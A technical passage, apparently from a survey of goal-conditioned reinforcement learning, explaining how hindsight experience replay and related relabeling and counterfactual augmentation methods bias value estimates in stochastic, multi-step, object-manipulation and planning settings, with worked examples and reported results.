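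Of the strategies for choosing hindsight goals, only the future strategy solved the sliding task almost perfectly. It worked best when k, the number of relabeled copies per original sample, was 4 or 8. With more copies, performance fell because too few samples kept their original goal. At k = 4, 80% of the training samples have hindsight goals.

### A jump to a random place

HER's inventors described a weakness of the method in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz et al., 2018). If an action takes the agent to a random state and ends the episode, it always looks perfect in hindsight, because the goal is replaced with the state the agent reached. They warned that HER could in theory make training impossible in extremely random environments, but they had not seen this happen in practice.

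To see the size of the error, suppose that there are ten places, each equally likely to be the agent's goal and equally likely to be where a jump lands. The agent trains with k = 4. Out of every 1,000 training samples of the jump that carry place 7 as their goal, one would expect these results:

| Source of the goal | Samples | Landed on place 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 200 | 20 |
| Hindsight goal | 800 | 800 |
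| All | 1,000 | 820 |

The jump appears to succeed 82% of the time, although its true success rate is 10%. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, its estimated value is 0.82. A sure route of three steps is worth 0.81, and one of four steps is worth 0.73. The agent will therefore jump whenever its goal is at least three steps away, and miss nine times out of ten. If it can walk between any two of the ten places, it never needs more than nine steps, so walking is always worth at least 0.43 and the agent should never jump.

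More data of the same kind does not change the 82% estimate, and raising k to 8 worsens it to 90%. With the original k and 1,000 places instead of ten, the true success rate falls to 0.1%, but the estimate stays at about 80%.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, turned the example into a theorem. They take any environment with finitely many states and goals and add an action that sends the agent to a uniformly random state and freezes it there. The theorem states that HER overestimates the value of the jump for every goal and every state in which the agent is not yet frozen, if HER's updates no longer change the values on average and the agent keeps trying every action and visiting every state.

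The proof compares the jump's true value with the value HER learns for it. The agent earns 1 for every time step it spends at its goal, so an agent frozen there collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). With S states, the jump has a 1/S chance of landing on the goal, so its true value from any other state is γ/(1 − γ) times 1/S. HER replaces 1/S with the share of its training samples in which the jump landed on the goal. This share is greater than 1/S whenever HER relabels any of the samples with the state reached.

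An overestimate does not always change what the agent does, since another action may still look better. Blier and Ollivier tested HER in a four-dimensional space that wraps around at the edges, where each move shifts the agent a fixed distance along one dimension and adds some random noise. With the jump available, HER failed to learn, while Q-learning with only the original goals succeeded. Without the jump, HER learned faster than any other method they tried, despite the noise. The harm from randomness therefore depends on how much an action's result depends on luck.

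### Choosing the goal after seeing the outcome

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify relabeling by noting that the goal influences the agent's actions but not the environment. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) gives the same reason and describes HER as still the most common form of goal relabeling. The premise holds for the jump because the landing place does not depend on the agent's goal, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the goal to the next state. But HER adds an arrow from the next state to the new goal.

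Each relabeled copy is individually correct, because an agent that jumped and landed on place 7 would also have landed there if place 7 had been its goal. But the collection of copies is biased, because HER gathers the jumps that landed on place 7 as examples for that goal and leaves out most of the jumps that landed elsewhere.

CRM avoids this because it makes a copy for every task state after every step, whatever happened. An algorithm could likewise relabel each jump with all ten places. Each jump would then produce one success and nine failures, and the estimate would be the correct 10%. If there were too many goals to list, a random sample would work, as long as the algorithm drew it independently of the outcome.

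Andrychowicz and colleagues tested almost exactly this with their "random" strategy. It picks hindsight goals from all the states the agent has visited during training, so the choice hardly depends on the outcome of any one episode. Every other strategy they tested solved the pushing and pick-and-place tasks almost perfectly, but this one did not. An episode usually does not reach a randomly chosen goal, so most relabeled copies contain no success to learn from. The future strategy selects successes, which makes it useful but also biased.

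The bias has a simple formula. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive how often each next state appears among samples with a given hindsight goal. Leaving out the original goal and the number of steps left in the episode, it is

p(s′ | s, a, g′) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(g′ | s′) / p(g′ | s, a).

Here p(g′ | s, a) is the probability that HER will pick g′ after action a in state s, and p(g′ | s′) is the same probability given the next state s′. For a jump that lands on place 7, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, which turns the true 10% into an estimate of 100%. Only the samples with original goals lower the estimate to 82%.

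According to Schramm and colleagues, an earlier correction, bias-corrected HER, assumed that the next state is independent of the goal given s and a, which is false for goals picked in hindsight. *ARCHER* (2018) linked the problem to hindsight bias in psychology, people's tendency to overrate how likely an outcome was once they know it happened. Schramm and colleagues say ARCHER weights samples with hindsight goals differently from the rest. But in the example with ten places, no positive weight for the hindsight samples gives the correct 10%.

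Some methods drop the original goals. Goal-conditioned supervised learning trains a policy to imitate its own relabeled trajectories, so a jump counts as a good demonstration of how to reach wherever it landed. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls this the approach's central limitation and adds negative feedback, so that the agent also learns from missing its original goal. Selecting on the outcome can cause similar problems when the hindsight goal is a return, when an algorithm assigns each trajectory to the task it suits best, or when the agent did nothing to cause the outcome.

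### Why HER works in deterministic environments

In a deterministic environment, s and a determine the next state, so s′ adds no information about which goal HER will pick. The ratio in the formula is then 1, and the bias disappears. Blier and Ollivier prove in a second theorem that HER's average update is a correct Q-learning update if the environment is deterministic, the agent can get from every state to every other, and it always has some chance of taking each action. If there are also finitely many states, HER can settle only at the optimal values.

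HER still changes how often the agent trains on each combination of state, action and goal. With a table, this affects only how fast the agent learns, but with a neural network it also affects how errors are distributed across those combinations. The theorem also does not rule out instability from the deadly triad when the agent uses a network.

The result answers much of the criticism of HER. Many simulated robots are deterministic, which would explain why Plappert and colleagues had not run into the bias. But the result also requires the agent to observe everything that affects the outcome. If a hidden gust of wind decides where a ball lands, the outcome of a throw is random from the agent's point of view, even if the physics is deterministic. HER will then overrate throws that reach their target only when the wind is right.

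### Reweighting the samples

Schramm and colleagues describe HER's error as survivorship bias. In one of their examples, a robot can take a short path through a square that disables it 75% of the time, or a longer, safe path. A goal beyond the risky square can become a hindsight goal only on trips where the robot got through. HER therefore underestimates the danger and takes the short path, while ordinary Q-learning takes the safe one.

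Their method, USHER, trains on a mixture of hindsight goals and goals drawn at random, and gives each sample the weight

w = p(g | s, a) / [ α · p(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · p(g | s′) ],

where α is the share of random goals. In the example with ten places, the original goals are random, so α is 0.2. A jump that lands on its goal gets a weight of 0.1/0.82, or about 0.12, and a miss gets 0.1/0.02 = 5. The 820 successes then count as 100 and the 180 misses as 900, which gives the correct 10%. In the cookie rooms, reweighting failed because the agent never found an empty room in one of the task states. Here, the random goals supply the failures that hindsight leaves out.

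The agent has to learn the probabilities in this formula, which are closely related to the values it is trying to estimate. USHER learns them with a second output of the value network. It also keeps the agent's original goal separate from the goal used to compute the reward, because the original goal determines how the agent acts and therefore which goals are later available for relabeling.

The corrected agent did much better in random environments and no worse in deterministic ones:

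- In a four-dimensional space with the jump, HER always jumped and failed, while USHER learned a successful policy.
- A simulated car trained with HER ran a red light, while USHER's waited for the light to change.
- A simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. HER reached a success rate of 55% and USHER 75%.
- A wheeled robot could take a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, HER succeeded about half the time and USHER almost always. On a physical robot with the path blocked, HER reached 4 of 10 goals and USHER 6, which is too few trials to show a difference.
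- On three deterministic tasks with a robot arm, USHER matched HER.

USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Schramm and colleagues say this mattered little in their experiments, where simulation and running the policy took most of the time. USHER's guarantee also requires the agent to observe the full state. The throwing task violates this condition because the agent cannot see the wind, which stays fixed for the whole episode. USHER underestimated its rewards there, though it still beat HER.

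Large weights also make the updates noisy, which is why Plappert and colleagues had expected this kind of correction to fail. USHER limits the weights to the range from 1/(1 + c) to 1 + c and performed best with c at about 0.3, which allows weights between 0.77 and 1.3. In the example with ten places, weights in that range would reduce the estimate only from 82% to 73%. The jump is an extreme case, however, and Schramm and colleagues found that the limits caused negligible bias in most of their environments once c exceeded 1.

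### Infinitely sparse rewards

Blier and Ollivier avoid hindsight goals. Their method addresses the problem that made HER necessary, that an agent in a large space almost never reaches its goal. If success means coming within ε of the goal in n dimensions, and moves are noisy, the chance of success shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. To compensate, they increase the reward in proportion to 1/εⁿ. In the limit, the target is a single point with an infinite reward, and the algorithm can calculate the reward's average effect instead of waiting for the agent to hit the point.

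The resulting algorithm, δ-DQN, learns a density q(s, a, g), which ranks the actions for each goal in the same order as the Q-function would. In a table, it makes two updates for each transition, where η is the learning rate and φ(s) is the goal that state s achieves:

q(s, a, φ(s)) ← q(s, a, φ(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η · [ γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g) ]

The first update adds the reward for the goal the agent had already achieved before it acted. The second spreads value backward for a goal g drawn at random. Neither goal depends on s′, so a lucky outcome cannot influence which goal is chosen, and the updates are unbiased even in stochastic environments.

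The drawback is high variance. The first update provides rewards quickly, but they spread to earlier states only when the random goal g happens to be useful there. δ-DQN learned well in the four-dimensional space with the jump and in six dimensions without it, where Q-learning with only the original goals failed. It also learned to move a robot arm to a target. But it could not learn to push a box, which HER learns easily, and it failed in the wraparound space above 15 dimensions, where HER still worked. Blier and Ollivier suggest choosing goals more closely related to the agent's current state, but see no obvious way to do this without bringing back HER's bias.

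### Lucky paths in stored data

Recent work has found a similar problem in agents that learn only from stored trajectories. *OGBench*, a benchmark for such agents, includes a maze with two black holes. Each teleports the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) notes that the dead end penalizes optimism about lucky outcomes.

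The results in *OGBench* (2024) suggest that a method that does well in an ordinary maze can do poorly in one with teleporters. Of six methods that learned to steer a point from short stored trajectories, only one made any progress in a giant maze without teleporters, reaching its goal 50% of the time. In the teleport maze, the same method succeeded 9% of the time, while the best method succeeded 44% of the time. The mazes also differ in layout, so luck may not explain the whole difference.

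In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) use "path mirage" to describe a failure in which a few lucky trajectories make an unreliable path look good. The methods they build on take some of their training goals from later in the same trajectory, as HER does. These methods' value estimates can also be optimistic because they use expectile regression, which gives errors a weight of κ when the target is above the estimate and 1 − κ when it is below. If one exit of a black hole is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, the true average is 0.33, but with κ = 0.7 the estimate settles at 0.54, even if every training goal is chosen at random.

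Their remedy, branch-aware graph planning, first trains a network to predict the next five steps from each state. States where the predictions are most uncertain, such as those near a black hole, become landmarks on a map. The agent then plans a route between landmarks. The weight of each connection depends on all the places that stored trajectories went next, and if any of them is a dead end for the current goal, the planner rules out the connection. The agent also trains on shorter pieces of trajectory, with goals from the same piece, which limits how far a lucky outcome can affect the values.

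Bae and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods, especially on long tasks with random outcomes. In one large maze without teleporters, their method reached 90% of its goals, compared with 91% for the method it extends. However, the planner may be too cautious. If the data include a failure, it would reject a shortcut that fails once in a thousand trips just as it would reject one that fails half the time.

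### A separate bias from multi-step returns

HER can also produce biased values without any luck, if the learner looks more than one step ahead. A one-step target passes a reward back by only one transition per update. An n-step target adds up the next n recorded rewards and bootstraps only from the state after them:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, π(sₙ, g′), g′)

Here π is the current policy, and the first action was taken in s₀. The target spreads rewards faster, but it includes actions that the agent chose for its original goal, and an agent pursuing the hindsight goal might have chosen differently. Ordinary replay has a milder form of this problem because its data come from earlier versions of the same policy. Plappert and colleagues point out that relabeled data are much further from the current policy because HER replaces the goal completely.

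Suppose a hindsight goal is two steps to the right and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent steps right, turns back because its original goal is on the left, and reaches the hindsight goal only later. Stepping right has a true value of 0.9, and a one-step target equals this once the value estimate for the next square is correct. A two-step target includes the step back, so it contains no reward and bootstraps from the starting square, which gives 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The two-step target therefore undervalues a good action, unlike the earlier error, which overvalued the jump.

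Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, show that, with deterministic policies, the n-step bias is

γ · [Q(s₁, π(s₁)) − Q(s₁, a₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · [Q(sₙ₋₁, π(sₙ₋₁)) − Q(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)].

Each term measures how much worse the recorded action was than the policy's own choice, so the bias tends to grow with more steps. In the example, the only term is 0.9 × (1 − 0.81), or about 0.17, which is the gap between 0.9 and 0.73. In their experiments with simulated robots, performance fell clearly when n was large.

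They propose two remedies. The first takes a weighted average of the targets for one step through n steps, with weights λ, λ², …, λⁿ. With λ = 0.5, the targets of 0.9 and 0.73 average to about 0.84, so this reduces the bias but does not remove it. The second trains a model of the environment and uses it to simulate what the current policy would do next, which replaces the bias from old actions with any errors in the model. Both methods learned from fewer samples than HER in tests on eight robot tasks.

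Longer returns still help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports results for two goals in one large maze. A one-step method called IQL reached the first goal 92% of the time and never reached the second. An n-step method reached the first 74% of the time and the second 31% of the time.

Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that the remedies of Yang and colleagues work only for small n. They divide the bias into "shooting" bias, which builds up on the way to the goal, and "shifting" bias, which builds up at the goal, where the agent has to stay, and then distorts the values of the states leading to it. Their algorithm limits the shifting bias by truncating the targets. To address the shooting bias, it learns an upper quantile of the targets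 instead of their average, because a high target usually comes from a trajectory with good actions. The algorithm generally outperformed HER and earlier multi-step methods, even with ten-step returns.

Wu and Chen studied only deterministic environments, and using the upper quantile depends on that determinism. Where outcomes are random, a high target may come from good luck instead of good actions. For example, an agent that learned the 95th percentile of the random jump's results would value the jump at 1, because the jump lands on the goal 10% of the time.

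## Outcomes the agent did not cause: objects in robot pushing

When a robot has to move an object, hindsight experience replay (HER) can reward outcomes that the robot did not cause. Suppose an arm has to push a block to a target but never touches the block. The block ends the episode where it started, so HER relabels the episode with that position as the goal and counts it as a success.

*Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) compares this to a soccer player who misses the ball in a penalty kick. Where the ball ends up depends on where it was before the kick, not on anything the player did.

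### Lessons in doing nothing

Each of these copies is true, because waving the arm in the air would have achieved the goal if the goal had been the block's starting place. If the agent used a table with a separate entry for every goal, it would learn from the copies only to leave a block alone once it is in the right place.

One problem is that relabeled samples from episodes in which the block never moved can make up most of the training data. Suppose the arm misses the block in 95 of 100 episodes, and 80% of the training samples have hindsight goals, as in HER with four relabeled copies per original. Then 76% of all samples show a block that is already at its goal, which almost never happens in the real task. At most 4% are relabeled samples from episodes in which the block moved.

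The other problem is that a neural network generalizes across goals, so high values for doing nothing can spread to goals where doing nothing is useless. Manela and Biess illustrate this with a version of the bit-flipping task that has an extra action, which changes no bits and ends the episode. The hindsight goal for this action is always the current string, so relabeling always counts it as a success, and the agent may learn to prefer it. They also tested HER on three simulated tasks in which a hand or a robot arm must pick up a ball and throw it at a target. HER's success rate stayed close to zero, yet its value estimates at the start of an episode were usually higher than those of agents that performed better.

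Their remedy is to drop a relabeled transition if the object was already at the hindsight goal before the action. This raised the success rate in all three tasks. The rule is safe in these tasks because real episodes end when the ball reaches its target. In a task where the block has to stay at the target, the rule would also remove transitions that teach the agent to leave it there.

The rule also fails for objects that move by themselves. In air hockey on a sloping table, a puck that the agent misses slides down to the agent's end. The puck has moved, so the rule keeps the copy, and the agent gets a reward for missing. To reject this copy, an algorithm must determine whether the puck would have ended up there anyway. Relabeling with language has a similar weakness. According to *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vision-language model asked to describe what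 a robot did will usually produce some instruction even if the robot only moved by accident.

### Would the object have moved the same way?

Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define an interaction by imagining that an object is absent. They divide the state into factors, usually one per object. Factor i interacts with factor j in a transition if removing i would change the probability of what happened to j:

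p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s without i)

A null counterfactual imagines what would have happened if one object had been absent. When a red ball deflects a blue one, the two interact, because the blue ball would have continued in a straight line without the red one. If the blue ball would have moved the same way regardless, the two did not interact.

The definition is based on removing one factor at a time, so it can miss some causes. If two obstacles stop a block and either alone would have stopped it, removing one doesn't change the outcome, so neither counts as interacting with the block.

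The agent cannot observe the world without the red ball, so it has to predict it. The algorithm, null counterfactual interaction inference (NCII), works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict each object's next state, with a mask that can hide other objects from the prediction. Ideally, the data include episodes in which some objects really are absent.
2. For each recorded transition, compare the log-probability of object j's actual next state with object i visible and with it hidden. If the difference exceeds a threshold, count this as an interaction. The standard threshold of 1 means that the outcome has to be about 2.7 times as likely with object i visible.
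3. Train a second network to predict the results of this test from the state and action. One evaluation of this network replaces a separate test for every pair of objects.
4. Retrain the first network with masks from the second, and repeat from step 2.

Robot simulations rarely include episodes without the robot, so for these Chuck and colleagues train a simpler model that predicts an object's next state from its current state alone. If that model predicts a step well, probably nothing else affected the object, so training can hide other objects at random for that step. Training gives extra weight to the steps that the model predicts badly, because interactions occur on only 0.01% to 0.5% of steps in many of the test domains and a network could otherwise ignore them.

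### Filtering trajectories before relabeling

Hindsight relabeling using interactions (HInt) applies this test to whole trajectories. It treats the objects and the agent's action as factors, and draws an arrow from one factor to another at the next time step whenever they interact. Each object also has an arrow to its own next state. If a path of arrows leads from an action to the target object, the agent influenced where the object went, and HInt picks a hindsight goal from the time steps after that influence began. Otherwise, HInt keeps the trajectory only with its original goal.

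A path can pass through other objects, as when a gripper pushes a stick and the stick pushes a block. But a single falsely detected interaction can complete a false path. For tasks with obstacles, Chuck and colleagues therefore require a direct interaction between the part that the agent controls and the target object. This requirement would exclude pushing with a stick.

The experiments combined HInt with DDPG in four simulated settings: Spriteworld, a frictionless environment where the agent steers one shape to knock another into a goal; a robot arm pushing a block; air hockey; and a robot in a kitchen. Over five runs per task, HInt learned at least as efficiently as HER and the other baselines, and up to four times as efficiently. In a sample of 3,000 Spriteworld goals, the filter removed trivial goals at the object's starting position, so the remaining goals more closely resembled those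 of the real task.

The table compares the error rates of NCII with those of the best earlier test, and the training times of HInt with those of HER:

| Domain | NCII errors | Best earlier test | HER | HInt with learned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spriteworld | 4.5% | 13.7% | 23.3 h | 62.2 h |
| Robot pushing | 5.1% | 6.2% | 15.3 h | 21.2 h |
| Air hockey | 11.3% | 14.3% | 4.6 h | 12.5 h |
| Kitchen | 7.2% | 19.7% | 8.5 h | 16.7 h |

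These error rates come from test data in which half the steps are interactions, so they are a poor guide to how often the learned test is wrong in a typical episode. If it reported a false interaction on 5% of ordinary steps, independently each time, an episode of 100 steps without contact would have a 99.4% chance of at least one false report. The filter would then keep almost everything and work no better than HER. But filtering with the learned test worked as well as filtering with the true contacts, and sometimes better. So false reports must have been much rarer than 5%, or concentrated in a few episodes, or removed by the filter's option to require a minimum number of interactions. Chuck and colleagues suggest that the learned test sometimes did better because it ignored contacts that barely moved the object.

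HInt does not correct HER's bias towards lucky outcomes. If a puck bounces off the edge of the paddle and happens to land in a corner, the agent has influenced the puck, so the corner can still become a hindsight goal.

Some of the same researchers later replaced the learned test with a distance rule. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, choose hindsight goals from later in the trajectory with the weight

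w = ε + exp(−|d − c| / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the robot and the object at that moment, c is a rough contact distance set by the designer, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Moments near contact get the most weight, but the small constant ε keeps every other moment possible. Their learner uses contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from randomly chosen ones.

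The extra training on contact is justified because the robot often cannot correct the object's path afterwards. Shen and colleagues prove, for a single contact, that any error in estimating its effect carries over into the object's later motion. For example, a five-degree error in a puck's direction puts it almost 9 cm off course after one meter. Their method improved on earlier contrastive methods by about 19.8% on average in simulation, and it raised the success rate of a real air hockey robot from 25% to 60%. The rule is much simpler than NCII, but it treats a near miss like a hit and needs a designer who knows roughly where contact happens.

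### Combining parts of two transitions

Steps without contact are also useful because they can be recombined. If a gripper and a block do not affect each other in either of two transitions, an algorithm can combine the gripper's movement from one with the block's movement from the other. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) call this CoDA in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. If n transitions each have m independent parts, there are nᵐ possible combinations, so 1,000 transitions with three parts would give a billion.

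CoDA uses a mask function, which takes a state and an action and returns which objects affect which at that moment. The algorithm finds a group of objects that is independent of the rest in each of two transitions and swaps that group between them. It then applies the mask function to the new state and action, and rejects the new transition if the group is no longer independent.

The condition behind this is local independence. For a gripper and a block, it is

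p(s′ | s, a) = p(gripper′ | gripper, a) · p(block′ | block).

This has to hold in both recorded states and in the new one, and the two factors on the right have to be the same in all three. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which is icy. The ground never changes within either room, so it seems to have no influence on how things move, but a movement recorded in the dry room would be wrong in the icy one.

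Pitis and colleagues describe goal relabeling and the counterfactual updates of reward machines as special cases of CoDA. Those methods rely on independence that holds everywhere. But a gripper and a block are independent only when they aren't in contact, so CoDA has to check for contact each time.

### A missed contact

As an illustration, take a straight track on which a gripper moves 3 cm per step and pushes the block ahead of it if they meet. Positions are in centimeters, and both objects are treated as points. The first three transitions are real, and the last two combine their parts:

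| Transition | Gripper | Block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 13 | 30 → 30 |
| B | 40 → 37 | 12 → 12 |
| C | 10 → 13 | 12 → 13 |
| Gripper from A, block from B | 10 → 13 | 12 → 12 |
| Gripper from B, block from C | 40 → 37 | 12 → 13 |

In the first combination, the gripper passes through the block. Neither A nor B involved contact, so only the final check on the new state can catch this. In the second combination, the block moves although the gripper is 28 cm away, which happens if the mask function misses the contact in C.

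Suppose the goal is to move the block to 13, with a reward of 1 on arrival. Moving the gripper right from 10 pushes the block to the goal, so the action's true value is 1. The first combination instead puts the gripper to the right of the block, where it can only push the block left, so the target is 0. If half the samples for this action come from that combination, its estimated value falls to 0.5. The second combination raises an estimate instead. A gripper at 40 can never push the block right, so the true value of moving left is 0, but an equal mix of real and impossible samples raises the estimate to 0.5. Bootstrapping would spread both biases to other value estimates.

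Some methods predict the new outcome with a model and reuse only the residual, the part of the recorded outcome the model did not predict. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) warns that this too can fail when the change involves contact. Recorded transitions alone do not determine how a particular outcome would have changed under a different action, so the method needs further assumptions about the physics.

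### Two errors with different costs

A learned causal test can miss a real interaction or invent one. What this does to the values depends on how the algorithm uses the test:

| Use of the test | Missed interaction | Invented interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering trajectories (HInt) | loses a useful hindsight goal | keeps a lesson in doing nothing |
| Swapping parts (CoDA) | can create an impossible transition | rejects a valid combination |

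The filter's mistakes change which relabeled transitions the agent sees, but they do not add physically impossible ones. They can slow learning, and with a neural network, keeping too many transitions that reward doing nothing can also inflate the values. When swapping parts, detecting an interaction that did not happen only reduces the amount of extra data, while missing a real one can bias the values directly. A test for swapping should therefore report an interaction when the evidence is unclear. In NCII, this would mean a lower threshold, since Chuck and colleagues found that a threshold that is too low produces false interactions and one that is too high misses real ones.

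CoDA's original experiments show how much swapping can help when the test is good enough. In a version of Pong with two paddles and a ball, an agent trained on 25,000 recorded transitions had a success score of 13.2. Adding an equal number of CoDA transitions, made with a learned mask function, raised the score to 43.8. With 250,000 recorded transitions, the best mix raised it from 78.2 to 87.8. In Spriteworld, a learned mask function also helped, but less than the true one.

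Pitis and colleagues wrote the independence test by hand for pushing a block and sliding two pucks with a robot arm. The test treats objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. HER then learned about twice as efficiently with CoDA as without it.

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, tried CoDA with a learned test on a similar task, in which a robot pushes two cubes and the agent learns only from stored data. This time, CoDA performed worse than no augmentation. The test used a transformer's attention weights, which indicate how much each input contributes to a prediction. In a simplified kitchen task, the robot's actions appeared from these weights to have little influence on anything, even the robot's own arm, so a version of CoDA that used the weights to detect the effects of actions created many impossible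 transitions.

Their own method, CAIAC, asks only whether the action affects each object. It measures how much knowing the action improves the prediction of the object's next state, and swaps objects for which the improvement is small. In a kitchen where other objects were often in unfamiliar positions, this made a large difference on two of the tasks:

| Task | No augmentation | CoDA | CAIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
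| Move the kettle | 7% | 18% | 81% |
| Open the microwave | 1% | 7% | 75% |

CAIAC assumes that objects rarely affect one another, which is reasonable for a kettle and a microwave but not for billiard balls. It also skips CoDA's final check, because the learned measure is unreliable for combinations unlike its training data, so it could accept the transition in which the gripper passes through the block. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tolerate a small fraction of such errors, and in their experiments the benefit of the valid combinations clearly outweighed the harm from the errors.

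*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022), the successor to CoDA, predicts the outcomes of new combinations instead of copying them. It first generates new states and actions from familiar parts, then predicts what happens next with a model that uses only the influences the mask allows. This also works when two objects depend on a common influence, and it lets the designer choose which situations the agent trains on. If the mask missed a contact, the model would still make errors, because it would have to predict the block's movement without knowing where the gripper is.

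Pitis and colleagues tested MoCoDA on a robot that has to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table with a hook, using data in which it only swept one. An agent trained on the recorded data succeeded 0.7% of the time. MoCoDA raised this to 38.7%, and to 84.0% when the generated data covered the possible box positions evenly. With a model that ignored the mask, which indicates which objects are independent, the corresponding rates were 29.3% and 26.0%. Knowing which objects are independent therefore helped, but the researchers gave the model its mask function, so the experiment did not test what happens when the mask is wrong.

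## Goals that hindsight never produces: unreachable targets in planning

Hindsight goals are always ones the agent has already reached, however the algorithm filters or weights them. An agent that trains only on such goals never trains on an impossible one, so nothing corrects its estimate of how far away an impossible goal is. If the estimates are stored in a table, that estimate keeps its initial value. A neural network extrapolates it from similar-looking goals, all of which were reachable.

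This does little harm while a designer supplies sensible goals, but some agents plan by proposing their own subgoals. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) study what happens when such a subgoal, which they call a target, is unreachable. They first posted the work in 2024 as *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision-Making*. In their agents, a generator network proposes targets, and an evaluator network estimates how hard each one is to reach. Both learn from relabeled transitions.

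### A shortcut through the lava

Zhao and colleagues built a grid game, SwordShieldMonster, in which they could compute the true distance between any two states. The agent moves one square at a time across a field with scattered lava, and touching the lava ends the episode. It has to pick up a sword and a shield, which it cannot put down, and then reach a monster that guards the only reward. Reaching the monster without both items also ends the episode.

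Skipper, one of the planners tested, builds a graph that connects the current state and the generated targets. It estimates the discount for traveling each connection and heads for the first target on the most valuable route.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the real route to a reward of 1 takes 15 steps, so it is worth 0.21. The generator proposes a square enclosed by lava. If the evaluator estimates that this square is three steps from the agent and four steps from the reward, the route through it will seem to be worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Skipper will then send the agent towards the square, and perhaps into the lava.

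A few bad targets can do a lot of damage because the planner picks whichever route looks best. Zhao (2025) reports in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that about 8% of the targets generated in this game were infeasible. If a planner considered 20 targets, each with an independent 8% chance of being infeasible, it would have an 81% chance of facing at least one infeasible target. Zhao and colleagues argue that no training method can eliminate such errors from a learned generator, especially in unfamiliar situations. They therefore let the generator make mistakes and train the evaluator to reject them.

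### Never reachable, or not reachable from here

About 3% of the generated targets were permanently infeasible, meaning they matched no state the agent could ever be in. Examples include the enclosed square and a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Relabeling with past states cannot produce these targets, because it uses only states the agent has been in.

Another 5% were temporarily infeasible: real states that the agent could not reach from its current one. An agent that has picked up the sword, for instance, can never again be without it. Whether relabeling covers these targets depends on where it takes its goals from. The "future" strategy, which uses later states of the same trajectory, never produces them. The "episode" strategy uses any state of the same trajectory, so it sometimes picks one that the agent has left behind for good. Even so, it misses some combinations:

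| Items the agent has | Items in a reachable target | Unreachable, but "episode" can supply it | Unreachable, and "episode" cannot supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any combination | – | – |
| sword | sword; both | none | shield only |
| shield | shield; both | none | sword only |
| both | both | none; sword only; shield only | – |

The last column exists because no trajectory contains both a state with only the sword and a state with only the shield. The training setup further limited which states appeared together in a trajectory. Episodes could start anywhere in the game, including with items already in hand, and a trajectory that starts with the sword contains no states without it. The dense lava also cut many episodes short.

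### An evaluator that counts steps

The evaluator learns D(s, g), the number of steps that the agent's current policy needs to get from state s to target g. After each transition from s to s′, it makes the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

If s′ satisfies the target, D(s′, g) is 0. If the episode ends at s′ without reaching the target, D(s′, g) is infinite.

An impossible target is never reached, so no update uses a distance of 0. Suppose the evaluator initially estimates that such a target is three steps away from every state. With a learning rate of 1, one round of updates raises the estimate to four, the next raises it to five, and the estimate keeps growing without limit. Bootstrapping therefore removes the error, as long as the target appears in the training data.

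The evaluator learns a probability distribution over D instead of a single number. In the experiments, this was a histogram with 16 bins, one for each distance from 1 to 15 steps and a last one for anything longer, including never arriving. Adding the first few bins gives the probability that the agent will reach the target within that many steps. If the histogram puts 60% on two steps, 30% on three and 10% in the last bin, the agent has a 90% chance of arriving within three steps but no chance of arriving in one. The same evaluator therefore works for planners that look one step ahead and those that use distant subgoals. But with only 16 bins, it cannot distinguish a target 20 steps away from an impossible one.

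Skipper needs discounts instead of distances, so the algorithm replaces each distance t in the histogram with γᵗ. An infinite distance becomes a discount of 0, which makes any route through an impossible target worthless. Relabeling cannot provide data on how to get from the enclosed square to the reward, because no recorded transition starts in an impossible state. But once the discount for reaching the square is 0, the estimate for the rest of the route no longer affects the route's value.

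A target can also stand for a set of states, such as a square and its neighbors. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the infeasible states from the set does not change the probability of reaching it. The evaluator should therefore reject a target only if every state in the set is infeasible.

### Adding impossible targets to the training data

To fill the gap in the data, Zhao and colleagues add two relabeling strategies:

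- "Generate" replaces the target of a sampled transition with one that the generator has just proposed. It covers permanently infeasible targets, as well as any temporarily infeasible ones that the generator produces. Because it uses the current generator, it keeps up as the generator's mistakes change.
- "Pertask" uses a state from any stored episode on the same map. It can pair an agent that has only the sword with a target that has only the shield. It also supplies distant targets, which short trajectories leave out.

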